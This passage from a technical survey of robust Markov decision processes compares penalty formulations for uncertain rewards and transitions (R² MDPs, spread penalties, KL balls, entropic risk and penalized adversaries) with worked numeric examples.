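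$$\tau\big[\kappa\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|d)-(1-\kappa)\,\mathcal H(\pi)\big].$$

They prove that this is a KL penalty with a flattened reference, proportional to $d(a)^\kappa$, plus a constant, so the adversary's budget is $\sum_a d(a)^\kappa e^{\Delta r(a)/\tau}\le1$. For a uniform $d$ and $\kappa=\tfrac12$, the rewards $(2,1)$ at $\tau=1$ become 1.967 for both actions, halfway between 1.620 at $\kappa=1$ and 2.313 at $\kappa=0$. Any $\kappa$ below 1 leaves the original reward outside the set, unless $d$ puts all its weight on one action. Jiralerspong and colleagues report that an algorithm based on this penalty found better candidates than its competitors on synthetic and real tasks, and that the candidates were still diverse. This supports using the penalty for search, but doesn't show that its reward set describes the errors in their proxy rewards.

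In the recommended version, $d$ varies, giving more weight to actions with higher estimated values. The adversary's budget in one state therefore depends on the agent's values, which depend on what the agent does later. This violates the condition that a penalty depend only on the action probabilities in its own state, so the guarantee against a fixed set of rewards no longer follows.

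## Uncertain transitions: a penalty that depends on the value function

A penalty for uncertain transitions has to contain the value function, because how much a wrong transition probability lowers the return depends on the value of the states the agent reaches instead. Derman and colleagues derived this penalty in 2021, and it appears as Theorem 2 in the 2023 version of their paper.

The short proof for rewards fails here, because a changed kernel also changes the visits, but the constraint formulation still works: the robust value of a policy is the largest $v$ that satisfies $v\le T^\pi v$ for every model in the set. Suppose the set is s-rectangular, and write $Z$ for a change to the nominal transition probabilities in state $s$, with one entry for each next state and action. The constraint in $s$ is then

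$$v(s)\le T^\pi v(s)+\min_{z\in\mathcal R_s}\langle\pi_s,z\rangle+\gamma\min_{Z\in\mathcal P_s}\sum_{a,s'}\pi(a|s)\,Z(s',a)\,v(s'),$$

where $T^\pi$ uses the nominal model. The last sum is an inner product between $Z$ and a table with entries $v(s')\pi(a|s)$, which Derman and colleagues write as $v\cdot\pi_s$. Both minima are therefore support functions with a minus sign. Together they amount to the penalty

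$$\Omega_s(\pi_s,v)=\sigma_{\mathcal P_s}(-\gamma\,v\cdot\pi_s)+\sigma_{\mathcal R_s}(-\pi_s),$$

which the robust Bellman operator subtracts from the nominal update. The robust and penalized values agree for every policy, as they do for uncertain rewards.

### Balls and the R² operators

For Euclidean balls, the new term has a simple form. The table $v\cdot\pi_s$ multiplies one list of numbers by another, so its norm is the product of their norms. With next-state values $(10,8)$ and a fair coin between two actions, the entries are 5, 5, 4 and 4. Their norm is 9.06, which equals $12.81\times0.707$. The full penalty is

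$$\|\pi_s\|\,\big(\rho_r+\gamma\,\rho_P\,\|v\|\big).$$

This penalty defines the R² MDPs of Derman and colleagues. The R² evaluation operator subtracts it from $T^\pi v(s)$, and the optimality operator then maximizes the result over policies. For a fixed $v$, the agent faces the same choice as with a Euclidean ball of reward errors of radius $\rho_r+\gamma\rho_P\|v\|$, so it may randomize.

### The radius condition

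The R² operators don't always contract. If two guesses of the value function differ by at most $d$ in every state, their Euclidean norms can differ by $\sqrt{|S|}\,d$, where $|S|$ is the number of states. The penalties can then differ by $\gamma\rho_P\sqrt{|S|}\,d$, in addition to the usual $\gamma d$. A contraction is guaranteed if

$$\rho_P<\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma\sqrt{|S|}}.$$

With 100 states, the radius must stay below 0.0111 when $\gamma=0.9$ and below 0.00101 when $\gamma=0.99$. With an $\ell_1$ ball, the limit doesn't depend on the number of states, so the radius can be up to 0.111 when $\gamma=0.9$.

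Derman and colleagues add a second condition to make the operators monotone, so that a higher guess never leads to a lower result. It requires $\rho_P$ to be at most the smallest value of $u^\top P_0(\cdot|s,\cdot)\,w$ over all non-negative vectors $u$ and $w$ of length 1. This minimum is the smallest transition probability out of $s$, because the entries of a non-negative vector of length 1 add up to at least 1. Derman and colleagues say that the condition's interpretation is unclear.

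This second condition is often stricter. With 100 next states, the smallest probability is at most 0.01, which is below 0.0111. If some state is unreachable from $s$ in one step, the only radius allowed is zero. Most grid worlds therefore violate the condition at any positive radius, because the agent moves only one cell at a time. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. On a 5×5 grid, Derman and colleagues found that R² evaluation converged to the same value as a direct robust solver and took far less time.

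The restriction on the radius rules out much of the uncertainty a designer would want to cover. Moving an amount $m$ of probability from one next state to another changes the transition probabilities by a Euclidean distance of $1.41m$, so a radius of 0.0111 covers a shift of at most 0.8 percentage points. Estimating a 50/50 transition from 1,000 observations leaves a typical Euclidean error of 0.022, twice the allowed radius. Convergence also slows as the radius approaches the limit. At $\rho_P=0.01$, the guaranteed contraction factor is 0.99 instead of 0.9, so reaching a given accuracy may take about ten times as many iterations.

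### Probability that disappears

An ordinary robust Bellman operator contracts at rate $\gamma$ for any radius, so the condition must come from the uncertainty set. The ball allows any small change to the transition probabilities, including changes that make them no longer sum to 1.

With next-state values $(10,8)$, nominal probabilities $(0.5,0.5)$ and a radius of 0.1, the worst change subtracts 0.078 from the first probability and 0.062 from the second. The penalty before discounting is $0.1\times12.81=1.28$, but the new probabilities add up to only 0.86. The adversary lowers the value mainly by removing 14% of the total probability, rather than by shifting probability to the worse state.

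If the changes must sum to zero, the adversary can move at most 0.0707 of probability from the better state to the worse one. The penalty is then 0.141, about a ninth as large.

The larger penalty also depends on an arbitrary constant in the rewards. Adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change which policy is best in an ordinary MDP that never ends. But if the constant raises both values by 100, the R² penalty increases from 1.28 to 15.4, while the penalty for changes that sum to zero stays at 0.141.

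This can change the agent's policy. Suppose one action leads to the two states with probabilities $(0.6,0.4)$ and another with $(0.5,0.5)$, the immediate rewards are equal, and the actions share a Euclidean budget of 0.1. If the changes to the probabilities must sum to zero, the agent always takes the first action. Under the R² penalty, it takes the first action with probability 0.556, which falls to 0.505 if both states' values are 100 higher.

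An extreme case has 100 states, uniform transitions and a reward of 1 everywhere, with $\gamma=0.9$. The return is 10 whatever the transition probabilities are, so there is nothing to protect against. The radius $\rho_P=0.01$ meets both conditions, and the R² value of a deterministic policy is

$$\frac{1}{1-0.9+0.9\times0.01\times10}=5.26.$$

The adversary lowers each of the 100 probabilities by 0.001, which removes a tenth of the total probability at every step. The R² value is still a lower bound on the worst case over genuine transition kernels, but a very loose one.

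### Penalizing the spread of values

Kumar, Levy and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Policy Iteration for Robust Markov Decision Processes via Regularization*, call the unconstrained ball unrealistic and require every change $z$ to a list of next-state probabilities to sum to zero. Subtracting a constant $\omega$ from every value then leaves $\langle z,v\rangle$ the same. The adversary's damage is therefore at most $\rho_P\|v-\omega\mathbf 1\|_*$ for every $\omega$, where $\mathbf 1$ is a list of ones. The smallest of these bounds is exact, so $\|v\|$ gives way to

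$$\kappa(v)=\min_\omega\|v-\omega\mathbf 1\|_*.$$

This measures how far the values are spread out. The table uses the next-state values $(10,8,3)$.

| Limit on the change in probabilities | Best $\omega$ | $\kappa(v)$ | Worst change per unit of radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_1$ ball | Midpoint of the range, 6.5 | Half the range, 3.5 | (−0.5, 0, +0.5) |
| $\ell_2$ ball | Mean, 7 | Root of the summed squared deviations, 5.10 | (−0.59, −0.20, +0.78) |
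| $\ell_\infty$ ball | Median, 8 | Top half minus bottom half, 7 | (−1, 0, +1) |

Kumar and colleagues label the $\ell_2$ version "variance", but it is the standard deviation times the square root of the number of states.

Their operator contracts at rate $\gamma$ without the kind of radius condition that R² MDPs need, but the radius must still be small enough that no probability becomes negative. When transitions are impossible under every action, they exclude the unreachable states from the set and from $\kappa$.

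In the three-state example, the start leads only to $G$ or $B$, whose values always differ by 1, so $\kappa$ for the $\ell_2$ ball is 0.707. If the probabilities after each action at the start may be off by 0.05 in Euclidean distance, the robust value of the start is 3.62, compared with a nominal value of 3.79. Lowering $p$ from 0.8 to 0.765 in the ordinary value gives the same result. The R² value, which uses the unconstrained ball of the same radius, is 2.63, so the loss relative to the nominal value is about seven times as large.

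When the radius is so large that the worst-case shift would make a probability negative, the spread formula gives only a lower bound on the robust value. For example, with nominal probabilities $(0.02,0.98)$, next-state values $(10,8)$ and a radius of 0.1, the formula gives a penalty of 0.141. But the adversary can move only 0.02 of probability away from the better state, so the true loss is 0.04.

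Derman and colleagues acknowledge that Kumar and colleagues' constraint makes the policies less conservative but requires more computation. For the $\ell_2$ ball, the extra computation is small because it only involves subtracting the mean before taking the norm.

Contamination sets avoid invalid kernels altogether. Kumar and colleagues discuss one from Wang and Zou (2021), in which the true probabilities are $(1-\eta)P_0+\eta P'$ for a fixed $\eta$ and an arbitrary distribution $P'$. The adversary sends the agent to the worst state in the whole MDP with probability $\eta$, so the expected next value becomes

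$$(1-\eta)\langle P_0,v\rangle+\eta\min_{s'}v(s').$$

Kumar and colleagues print the last term with the largest value and a minus sign, which doesn't fit an agent that maximizes rewards. If $\eta$ is the same everywhere, the last term is the same for every state and action, so it can't affect the agent's choices. The robust policy is therefore the best policy of an ordinary MDP with discount factor $\gamma(1-\eta)$. For example, $\gamma=0.9$ and $\eta=0.1$ give a discount factor of 0.81.

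### The best policies

Let $Q(s,a)$ be the nominal reward of an action plus the discounted robust value of the next state. For (s,a)-rectangular $\ell_p$ balls, Kumar and colleagues obtain

$$v(s)=\max_a\big[Q(s,a)-\rho_r(s,a)-\gamma\,\rho_P(s,a)\,\kappa(v)\big].$$

The agent takes the action with the best penalized value. Actions with well-estimated transitions have a small radius and therefore an advantage.

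If the radii are the same everywhere, this advantage disappears, and so does any effect on behaviour. The following argument is not in their paper. Let $v^*$ be the ordinary optimal value function, and suppose that $\kappa$ includes all states. Subtracting a constant from every value leaves $\kappa$ the same, so the robust value function is $v^*$ minus the constant

$$\frac{\rho_r+\gamma\,\rho_P\,\kappa(v^*)}{1-\gamma},$$

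and the robust agent behaves exactly like one that ignores the uncertainty. The R² penalty with equal radii also leaves the best policy unchanged. To influence behaviour, an (s,a)-rectangular ball needs radii that vary, or a set of reachable states that does. (In tasks where episodes can end, equal radii act as an extra cost per step and favour shorter episodes.)

With an s-rectangular ball, the actions in a state share a budget and the penalty is $\sigma\|\pi_s\|_q$, where $\tfrac1p+\tfrac1q=1$ and

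$$\sigma=\rho_r+\gamma\,\rho_P\,\kappa(v).$$

For finite $p$, the optimal value solves

$$\sum_a\max\big(Q(s,a)-v(s),0\big)^p=\sigma^p,$$

and for $p>1$ the agent chooses each action with probability proportional to $\max(Q(s,a)-v(s),0)^{p-1}$. With $p=2$ and known transitions, this is the rule found earlier for Euclidean reward errors. Uncertain transitions only increase the radius, by an amount that depends on the spread of the values.

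The earlier one-state example had two actions, worth 1 and 0.8, and a radius of 0.5. Adding a third action worth 0.3 doesn't change the best policy for the $\ell_1$, $\ell_2$ or $\ell_\infty$ ball, because the guarantees of those policies (0.65, 0.561 and 0.5) are all above 0.3.

Kumar and colleagues also print an algorithm for the Euclidean case, but its update doesn't solve the equation above. If the agent uses the $k$ best actions, the correct root is

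$$v(s)=\frac1k\Big[\sum_i Q_i-\sqrt{k\sigma^2+\big(\textstyle\sum_i Q_i\big)^2-k\sum_i Q_i^2}\;\Big].$$

They point out that designers usually set the coefficient of a policy penalty more or less arbitrarily, while $\sigma$ follows from the radii and the values. $\sigma$ also changes as the agent learns, so a fixed coefficient can't reproduce it throughout training.

### KL balls

A KL ball is the set of probability distributions over next states whose KL divergence from the nominal distribution is at most $\rho_P$. These distributions all assign zero probability to any next state that has zero probability under the nominal model.

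The worst case doesn't reduce to a norm. Replacing the limit with a price $\lambda$ per unit of divergence turns the adversary's problem into the conjugate of a KL penalty, which is the log-sum-exp formula from MaxEnt RL with the signs reversed. Choosing the price that enforces the limit gives

$$\min_{\mathrm{KL}(P\|P_0)\le\rho_P}\langle P,v\rangle=\max_{\lambda>0}\Big[-\lambda\log\sum_{s'}P_0(s')\,e^{-v(s')/\lambda}-\lambda\rho_P\Big].$$

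The adversary's problem over all next states is now a search over the single number $\lambda$. The search is easy because the bracket is concave in $\lambda$, but the best $\lambda$ depends on both $v$ and $P_0$. The worst-case distribution is proportional to $P_0(s')e^{-v(s')/\lambda}$, so it shifts probability smoothly towards states with low values. If the limit on the adversary were replaced by a penalty with fixed weight $\lambda$, no search would be needed. Risk-sensitive control uses this fixed penalty.

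For the values $(10,8)$ again, with $\rho_P=0.01$, the loss is 0.141 when the nominal probabilities are $(0.5,0.5)$, the same as for the Euclidean ball of radius 0.1 with changes that sum to zero. The loss falls to 0.090 for $(0.9,0.1)$, 0.079 for $(0.1,0.9)$ and 0 for $(0,1)$, whereas the spread formula gives 0.141 in every case.

For small radii, the loss is approximately $\sqrt{2\rho_P}$ times the standard deviation of the next state's value under the nominal probabilities. The penalty therefore still measures spread, but it weights each state by its nominal probability. A disastrous state with zero nominal probability adds nothing to the penalty at any radius.

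If the actions in a state share one KL budget, the search is still over a single number, but the exponent contains $\pi(a|s)v(s')$ instead of $v(s')$, and the logarithms are summed over the actions. The penalty no longer separates into a norm of the policy times a spread of the values, so it doesn't provide a coefficient for a standard policy regularizer. Derman and colleagues credit Grand-Clément and Kroer (2021) with faster Bellman updates for these uncertainty sets.

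### One budget for all transitions

When the rewards were uncertain, a budget shared across states led to a penalty on visits and a tractable problem. Uncertain transitions are harder to handle because the return multiplies uncertain probabilities. Suppose an agent has to pass two gates, each with probability 0.8, to collect a reward of 1. Its expected return is 0.64. If the adversary can lower each probability by 0.1, the return falls to 0.49. If the two reductions share a Euclidean budget of 0.1, the worst case is to lower each probability by 0.071, for a return of 0.532. Over a long horizon, the return contains products of many uncertain probabilities, and minimizing such a function over a general convex set is hard.

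In an r-rectangular set, every next-state distribution mixes $r$ shared distributions with fixed weights, and the adversary chooses only the shared distributions. Grand-Clément shows that evaluating a policy is NP-hard even for $r=1$, when every state has the same uncertain next-state distribution.

The proof, which he credits to ChatGPT, encodes a network as an MDP with one state per node. The agent gets 0 for moving between connected nodes and 1 for any other move, including staying put. If the adversary chooses the distribution $p$, the expected reward at each step after the first is the probability that two independent draws from $p$ are not connected. With $\gamma=1/2$, the discounted return equals this probability. Motzkin and Straus proved that its minimum over $p$ is 1 divided by the size of the largest clique, a group of nodes that are all connected to each other. In a triangle,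 for example, the worst $p$ is uniform and the return is 1/3. An efficient method for finding the worst case would therefore find largest cliques, which is NP-hard.

The proof relies on rewards that depend on the next state. If they don't, the value function alone determines the worst choice of each shared distribution. The same choice is then worst for every state and action, so the coupling doesn't restrict the adversary. Grand-Clément proves that every stationary policy has the same worst case over the r-rectangular set as over the smallest (s,a)-rectangular set that contains it. This makes the problem tractable, but it also means that this form of coupling doesn't reduce pessimism.

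*Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* puts a single $\ell_p$ ball of radius $\rho_P$ around the entire kernel, with the constraint that changes sum to zero. The ball is a union of (s,a)-rectangular sets, one for each way of dividing the budget into separate radii $b(s,a)$. For a given division, the adversary shifts probability in the same direction $k$ after every state-action pair, and only the size of the shift varies. The worst-case return is therefore

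$$J_{\text{rob}}(\pi)=J(\pi)-\gamma\max_{b,k}\frac{\langle\mu,b\rangle\,\langle k,v^\pi\rangle}{1+\gamma\langle k,v_b^\pi\rangle},$$

where $v_b^\pi$ is the value function the policy would have if $b$ were the reward. Every quantity in the formula refers to the nominal model. The first factor measures how much of the budget lies on the agent's path, and the second how much value a unit shift destroys. The denominator corrects for the fact that a shift also changes how often the agent later visits states where the adversary has budget left.

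In the three-state example, with a budget of 0.05 applied entirely to $a_1$ at the start, the two factors are 0.263 and 0.707. The denominator is 1 because $G$ and $B$ both lead straight back to the start. The penalty is 0.167, which again gives a value of 3.62.

The paper argues that the known hardness proof doesn't apply to such balls because it requires a set defined by many linear constraints. Another proof might still show hardness, so the complexity remains open. The proposed algorithm finds the penalty by bisection (the paper's lemma states the search rule backwards, but the algorithm has it right). For $p=2$, each step requires maximizing $\|Ax\|_2$ over non-negative vectors $x$ of bounded length. This problem is NP-hard for general matrices $A$, although the matrices here have a special structure.

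The paper solves that step approximately, using eigenvectors. Given equal computing time, this method found much larger penalties than random sampling of kernels. A general-purpose local optimizer found slightly larger penalties than the eigenvector method on average, but it sometimes got stuck. Every kernel in the set gives a lower bound on the true penalty, so the optimizer's larger values show that the eigenvector method can miss the worst case. When it does, an agent relying on it would overestimate its guaranteed return.

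Finding the best policy is harder still, because the set over which the agent optimizes appears not to be convex. The formula also assumes that every kernel in the ball is valid, which again excludes problems with impossible transitions unless the ball is modified. The paper leaves KL balls to future work.

A limit on how often the adversary may act is easier to handle. In the "lightning does not strike twice" model, the transitions may deviate from the nominal kernel at most $k$ times along a trajectory. Grand-Clément rewrites this as a game whose state includes the number of deviations so far, so dynamic programming works again. In the three-state example with radius 0.05, the start state has value 3.76 if the adversary can deviate once, 3.73 if twice and 3.62 if there is no limit.

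The agent's best action can depend on how many deviations have occurred, so the agent needs to count them. But it usually sees only the next state, which rarely reveals which distribution produced that state.

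## A penalized adversary and risk-sensitive control

A penalty on departures from the nominal transitions can replace the hard limit on the adversary. This is also called regularization, but raising the penalty's weight has the opposite effect on robustness from raising the weight of an entropy or KL penalty on the agent's policy. A KL penalty on the policy lowers the agent's return, and a higher weight protects against larger reward errors. The adversary's penalty is added back to the return, so a higher weight restrains the adversary and protects the agent less.

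### From a KL price to entropic risk

Suppose an action leads to next states with values $V$ and nominal probabilities $P_0$. The adversary may replace $P_0$ with any distribution $P$ at a price of $1/\beta$ per unit of KL divergence, so it solves

$$\min_P\Big[\mathbb E_P V+\tfrac1\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(P\|P_0)\Big].$$

Let $P^*(s')$ be proportional to $P_0(s')e^{-\beta V(s')}$. Substituting this definition turns the bracket into

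$$-\tfrac1\beta\log\mathbb E_{P_0}e^{-\beta V}+\tfrac1\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(P\|P^*).$$

Only the last term depends on $P$, and it is zero at $P=P^*$. The worst case is therefore $-\frac1\beta\log\mathbb E_{P_0}e^{-\beta V}$. In finance, the negative of this expression is called the entropic risk measure, and $\beta$ is the degree of risk aversion.

With $V=(10,0)$, $P_0=(0.9,0.1)$ and $\beta=0.1$, the mean value is 9 and the risk-adjusted value is 8.41. The adversary raises the probability of the bad outcome from 0.10 to 0.23, which lowers the mean to 7.68 and incurs a penalty of 0.73. For small $\beta$, the risk-adjusted value is below the mean by about $\beta/2$ times the variance. As $\beta$ grows, it falls towards 0, the worst outcome that the nominal model allows.

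The risk-adjusted value is not itself a guaranteed return, since the return under the adversary's distribution is only 7.68. What it provides is a guarantee that weakens as the model error grows:

$$\mathbb E_PV\ \ge\ 8.41-10\,\mathrm{KL}(P\|P_0)\quad\text{for every }P.$$

If the true probability of the bad outcome is 0.2, the bound is 7.97 and the true mean is 8. If it is 0.5, the bound is 3.31 and the true mean is 5.

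MaxEnt RL and KL-penalized RL apply the same formula to actions with the sign of the exponent reversed. Suppose the agent chooses between two actions worth 10 and 0, its reference policy is $(0.9,0.1)$, and the penalty is again 10 per unit of divergence. The value is $10\log(0.9e+0.1)=9.35$, and the agent takes the better action with probability 0.96. The log-sum-exp over actions raises the value above the reference average of 9 because the agent moves probability towards good outcomes, whereas the log-sum-exp over next states lowers the value because the adversary moves probability towards bad ones.

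With deterministic dynamics, the transition penalty has no effect at any $\beta$, because the adversary, as with a KL ball, can't put probability on next states that the nominal model rules out. In the three-state example, it can therefore change the transitions only at the start. An entropy penalty on the policy changes behaviour whether or not the dynamics are random.

### What is equal to what

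A risk-sensitive agent treats its model as correct but penalizes variability in outcomes. In the version that Howard and Matheson introduced in 1972, it minimizes $\mathbb E\,e^{-\beta G}$, where $G$ is the total reward. Jacobson related exponential criteria to differential games in 1973 (cited in *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria*, 2023).

Osogami (2012), in *Robustness and risk-sensitivity in Markov decision processes*, connects this agent to the penalized adversary for problems with a finite horizon and no discounting. He works with costs. In terms of rewards, his result for a deterministic policy $\pi$ is

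$$-\tfrac1\beta\log\mathbb E\,e^{-\beta G}=\min_P\,\mathbb E_{\pi,P}\Big[G+\tfrac1\beta\sum_t\mathrm{KL}\big(P(\cdot|s_t,a_t)\,\|\,P_0(\cdot|s_t,a_t)\big)\Big].$$

The proof applies the one-step derivation repeatedly, which works because the entropic risk of a total equals the entropic risk of its conditional entropic risks. Osogami calls the two problems equivalent if they have the same optimal action in every state. His proof gives the stronger result that the two sides agree for each policy.

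He gives the weight on the KL term as the risk parameter, but his definition of entropic risk requires its reciprocal. In the example above, using the risk parameter would make the weight 0.1 instead of 10 and lower the value from 8.41 to 0.23.

Discounting breaks this link. If the agent minimizes $\mathbb E\,e^{-\beta G}$ for a discounted total $G$, its effective risk aversion shrinks by a factor of $\gamma$ with each step, and the best action can depend on the time. Zhang, Hu and Li (2023), in *Soft Robust MDPs and Risk-Sensitive MDPs*, keep the risk aversion constant by defining the value through a recursion instead:

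$$V^\pi(s)=\sum_a\pi(a|s)\Big[r(s,a)-\tfrac\gamma\beta\log\mathbb E_{s'\sim P_0}e^{-\beta V^\pi(s')}\Big].$$

They prove that this value equals the worst-case return against an adversary who incurs the KL penalty at every step. The equality holds for the state and action values of every stationary policy and for the optimal values. The adversary may change the kernel between steps, but the worst kernel is the same at every step. Some deterministic policy is optimal. This is the strongest of the four claims called "equivalent".

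The theorem holds for any convex risk measure, meaning one that is convex, falls when outcomes improve, and falls by $m$ when every outcome improves by $m$. The adversary's penalty is the convex conjugate of the risk measure. If the penalty is zero inside a set of transition distributions and infinite outside it, the problem is an ordinary (s,a)-rectangular robust MDP. The penalty doesn't depend on the agent's policy. Zhang and colleagues contrast this with earlier equivalences for Markov risk measures, in which the adversary's set generally changes with the policy.

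The value given by Zhang and colleagues' recursion differs from two similar quantities. The first is the exponential utility of the discounted return. Suppose a reward of 10 arrives two steps from now with probability 0.9, all the uncertainty resolves at the second step, and $\gamma=0.9$. With $\beta=0.1$, the recursion gives 6.82, while the exponential utility has a certainty equivalent of 6.92. The second is a risk measure that also counts the agent's own randomness. If the agent flips a fair coin to choose between a certain 10 and a certain 0, the recursion gives the plain average, 5, whereas including the coin flip in the risk gives 3.80 with the same $\beta$. Zhang and colleagues note that counting the agent's randomness doesn't change the optimal value when the best policy is deterministic, as it is for entropic risk, but that it may do so once a penalty on the policy is added.

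Hard limits on the adversary also correspond to risk measures. Suppose the adversary may multiply any transition probability by at most $1/\alpha$. Osogami shows that the agent should then maximize, at each step, the average over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes, called the conditional value at risk (CVaR). With $\alpha=0.5$, the adversary in the running example doubles the probability of the bad outcome to 0.2, and the value is 8. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (Chow, Tamar and colleagues, 2015) proves that the CVaR of the total cost equals the expected cost under the worst modelling errors within a given budget. *Markov Decision Processes with Recursive Risk Measures* (Bäuerle and Glauner, 2020) extends the recursive approach from entropic risk to a broader class of risk measures and connects it to distributionally robust MDPs.

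### Learning with a penalized adversary

For uncertain rewards, an agent can estimate the policy gradient from experience in the nominal model. For uncertain transitions, the gradient that Zhang and colleagues derive has the usual form but averages over trajectories from the worst-case kernel. In the running example, the bad outcome should make up 23% of the samples, but it makes up only 10% of nominal experience. They prove that exact gradient ascent reaches the best policy in small problems, provided every policy visits every state under its own worst-case kernel. They describe estimating the gradient from nominal samples as exceptionally challenging.

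Their alternative for a fixed dataset uses the risk formula. The logarithm of an expectation is hard to estimate from single samples, so they learn the expectation itself,

$$Z(s,a)=\mathbb E_{s'\sim P_0}\,e^{-\beta\max_{a'}Q(s',a')},$$

by ordinary regression, and then recover $Q=r-\frac\gamma\beta\log Z$. No search for the worst kernel is necessary. But the bound on the number of samples contains the factor $\big(\frac1\beta e^{\beta/(1-\gamma)}\big)^2$. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma=0.9$, this is about 740 at $\beta=0.1$, 12,200 at $\beta=0.01$ and 485 million at $\beta=1$.

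The growth at small $\beta$ probably comes from the method, because the problem approaches ordinary reinforcement learning as $\beta$ shrinks. $Z$ is then close to 1 for every action, and dividing its logarithm by $\beta$ magnifies small errors. At large $\beta$, the value depends on rare bad outcomes that a dataset may hardly contain. Zhang and colleagues don't know whether the exponential factor is unavoidable, but they cite results in similar settings that suggest it is.

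### Why one price doesn't match one radius

A Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ links the penalized problem to the KL ball. The formula for the ball optimizes over $\lambda$, and its objective at each $\lambda$ is the penalized value with penalty coefficient $\lambda=1/\beta$, minus $\lambda\rho_P$. In the running example, with a penalty coefficient of 10, the adversary chooses a distribution at a KL divergence of 0.073 from the nominal one. A ball with that radius therefore has the same worst distribution, and its worst-case value is $8.41-0.73=7.68$.

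The match holds only for that action. The table shows what happens for other actions if the agent keeps either the penalty coefficient or the radius fixed.

| Next-state values | Nominal probabilities | Bad outcome at $\beta=0.1$ | Radius that matches $\beta=0.1$ | Bad outcome at radius 0.073 | $\beta$ that matches radius 0.073 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 0) | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.232 | 0.073 | 0.232 | 0.10 |
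| (1, 0) | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.109 | 0.0005 | 0.232 | 1.0 |
| (10, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.731 | 0.111 | 0.689 | 0.080 |

An adversary with a fixed radius distorts the probabilities just as much when the stakes are small as when they are large, whereas one with a fixed penalty rate barely distorts them when the stakes are small. Multiplying every reward by 10 therefore leaves the best policy for a fixed radius unchanged, but has the same effect on the best policy against a penalized adversary as raising $\beta$ tenfold. A designer has to choose $\beta$ relative to the scale of the rewards, while the radius describes only the error in the model.

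A penalized adversary can reproduce a fixed radius if the penalty coefficient $\lambda(s,a)$ can vary by state and action and each reward is lowered by $\gamma\lambda(s,a)\rho_P$. But the right coefficients depend on the optimal robust values, so they are known only after solving the robust problem. The same difficulty arises in choosing a lasso coefficient to match a given constraint.

A single price does match a single budget if the budget covers a whole trajectory. In Osogami's formula, the expected sum of the KL terms is the divergence between two distributions over complete trajectories. If the adversary may spend at most $R$ on that sum, and may vary its choices over time, the best guarantee is

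$$\max_\beta\Big[\max_\pi\Big(-\tfrac1\beta\log\mathbb E_\pi e^{-\beta G}\Big)-\tfrac R\beta\Big].$$

Dynamic programming solves the inner problem for each $\beta$, so a search over the single number $\beta$ handles a budget shared across time. The earlier difficulty with shared budgets doesn't arise here because the adversary can respond to events as they occur instead of committing to one kernel.

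Zhang and colleagues use "soft robust" for the penalized adversary, but in *RASR* (2022) the term describes an agent with a probability distribution over possible models.

### Penalties on both sides

An agent can pay for departing from a reference policy while the adversary pays for departing from the nominal transitions. Rosas, Hyland and Polani (2026), in *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making*, write both penalties into one equation. Let $F^\beta[X]=\frac1\beta\log\mathbb E\,e^{\beta X}$, which is above the mean of $X$ for positive $\beta$ and below it for negative $\beta$. Then

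$$V(s)=F^{\beta_a}_{a\sim\pi_0}\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\,F^{\beta_s}_{s'\sim P_0}[V(s')]\Big].$$

A finite positive $\beta_a$ with $\beta_s=0$ gives KL-penalized RL. An infinite $\beta_a$ with a finite negative $\beta_s$ gives the penalized adversary.

Suppose a risky action leads to a value of 10 with probability 0.9 and 0 with probability 0.1, a safe action always leads to 8.5, and there is no discounting. With a uniform reference policy, $\beta_a=1$ and no adversary, the agent takes the risky action with probability 0.62. With an adversary whose penalty weight is 10 ($\beta_s=-0.1$), the risky action is worth 8.41 and its probability falls to 0.48. The policy penalty alone makes the choice more random but doesn't change which action the agent prefers.

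Rosas and colleagues show that the limit $\beta_s\to-\infty$ gives the smallest value among the next states with positive nominal probability, which is 0 in the running example. A KL ball gives that value only if its radius is at least $\log 10=2.3$. Their description of the robust Bellman equation for a KL ball as this limit is therefore true only when the ball is very large.

The paper's broader aim is to explain when a Bellman equation exists. A decision problem has transition probabilities, a return, and a rule for aggregating uncertain returns into one number. The paper identifies three dualities, each of which holds one of these fixed and shows how a change to one of the other two can be expressed as a change to the other. For example, risk aversion can enter through the aggregation rule or through a penalty added to the return. Among the aggregation rules that average a transformed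 return and then undo the transformation, only the exponential ones are compatible with adding up rewards, so exponential utility has a simple recursion and most other utilities need a larger state. Rosas and colleagues say that each duality was already known and present the synthesis as their contribution.

Gu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Regularized Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes with Linear Function Approximation*, give a learning algorithm for an agent that faces adversarial transitions and a KL penalty for deviating from a reference policy. Every next-state distribution is a mixture, with known weights, of $d$ unknown distributions. The adversary changes each of these $d$ distributions separately, and the size of each change is either limited or penalized. Gu, He and colleagues prove that a robust Bellman equation still holds and that the best policy has the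 same exponential form as under a KL penalty alone, but with $Q$ computed under the worst-case transitions. By the earlier result on KL penalties, this agent is robust to transition errors and to reward errors within the KL budget at the same time, because the worst reward change for a given policy does not depend on the transitions.

Total variation, the amount of probability moved, can replace KL divergence as the measure of transition changes. If the adversary is penalized $\sigma$ per unit moved, the worst-case value is the nominal average of $\min(V,\,V_{\min}+\sigma)$, where $V_{\min}$ is the lowest value of any state. Limiting the total amount moved to a fixed radius gives a similar formula, but the cap on the values is re-optimized each time instead of being set by $\sigma$. With values $(10,0)$, the penalized adversary does nothing if $\sigma$ is above 10 and moves all the probability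 to the state worth 0 if $\sigma$ is below 10. The penalized adversary can also lower values when the dynamics are deterministic. For example, a certain 10 becomes worth 4 if $\sigma=4$ and the lowest-valued state is worth 0.

The algorithm repeatedly collects an episode in the nominal environment, estimates $Q$ by regression with a bonus for rarely tried actions, and updates the policy. Gu and colleagues summarize its average shortfall after $K$ episodes of $H$ steps as $d^2H^2/\sqrt K$, up to logarithmic factors. In their theorem as printed, the bound is also divided by a constant that measures how well every policy explores. With their features, that constant is at most $1/d$, so the printed bound is at least $d^3H^2/\sqrt K$.

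The algorithm was tested on a simulated problem with five states and three steps, designed so that the best first action at test time was the opposite of the best one in training. It held up better than three non-robust methods, especially when the transitions changed a lot, and did as well as or slightly better than a robust method with no policy penalty. Lowering $\sigma$ brought its performance close to that of the robust method at a radius of 0.3. Two of the non-robust methods also update their policies gradually from a uniform one, so the protection against changed transitions in this test came mainly from the adversary rather than the soft policy.

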